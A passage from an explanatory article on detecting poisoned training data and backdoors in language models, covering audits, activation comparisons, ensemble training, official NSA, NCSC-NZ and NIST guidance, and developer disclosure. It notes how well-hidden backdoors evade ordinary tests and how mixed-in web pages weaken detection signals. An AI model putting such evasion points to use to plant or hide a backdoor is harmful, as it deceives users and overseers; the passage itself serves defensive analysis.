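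Redefinition is also easier to find by testing a finished model. Auditors can ask ordinary questions, without a trigger, about subjects that attackers are likely to target, and check the answers against reliable references. But they have to choose the right subjects, and there are far more medicines, companies and people than anyone could check by hand.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor like the one in Hu and colleagues' agents. The NSA suggests that abrupt, dramatic changes in a system's behaviour are more likely to come from an attack than from gradual changes in its input data, but a well-hidden backdoor causes no such change until someone triggers it.

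Examining a model's internal activity can help detect poisoning. Minder and colleagues compared this activity before and after narrow fine-tuning and could usually identify the general aim of the fine-tuning. But mixing ordinary web pages into the fine-tuning data weakened the signs, and pretraining data consist largely of such pages. The comparison also requires a copy of the model from before the poisoning, which doesn't exist if the poison was there from the start.

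NCSC-NZ also recommends training several models on different parts of the data and investigating those that behave differently. This could reveal a redefined concept if the poison is concentrated in one part of the data and the auditors ask about that concept. If the poison is spread evenly, all the models may make the same mistake. Models with and without a backdoor will behave alike unless a test happens to include the trigger. NCSC-NZ warns that the method is complex and may be impractical where the risk is low. For the largest language models, training even one extra copy is very expensive.

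Auditors also need to test the version that people will use, since later training can weaken or strengthen a planted behaviour.

### Official guidance and what developers disclose

In their 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners treat poisoned web data as a practical threat. They recommend digital signatures and a permanent log of changes to training data, and advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data to avoid using it. They call filtering data at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and say they can't yet prescribe exact methods for it.

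Some guidance advises organisations that use somebody else's model to ask for certification that its training data contained no known compromised material. Such a certificate would not cover undiscovered poison. It is more useful to ask developers to describe their filtering methods and provide test results showing that the methods work, which the same guidance also recommends.

The guidance from March 2026 emphasises prevention over detection. It advises organisations to isolate and test outside data before using it, and to keep an inventory of their AI systems' components. According to the National Law Review, NIST's preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI extends supplier checks to the provenance and integrity of data.

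Neither set of joint guidance recommends that developers count the sources for each concept to protect against poisoning. NSA comes closest by recommending that training data represent all the relevant information on a topic, but it presents this as a remedy for statistical bias.

Developers vary greatly in what they disclose. Those behind open datasets such as Dolma 3 publish their sources and processing tools, which allowed Graf and colleagues to test the filters. *Reflections and New Directions* describes the origins of many other models' pretraining data as complex and opaque. Some companies publish research on the threat. Anthropic, for example, took part in the study behind the 250-document figure. Anand (2026) was still presenting that figure to businesses as a warning in December, in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*. But customers can't tell from research on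 deliberately poisoned models how well a company checked the data for the model they are using.

Publishing filters can also help attackers, because they can test their poison against them. Developers could limit this risk by keeping the filters private while publishing how often their protections caught test poison and how many independent sources they had for sensitive subjects such as medicines.
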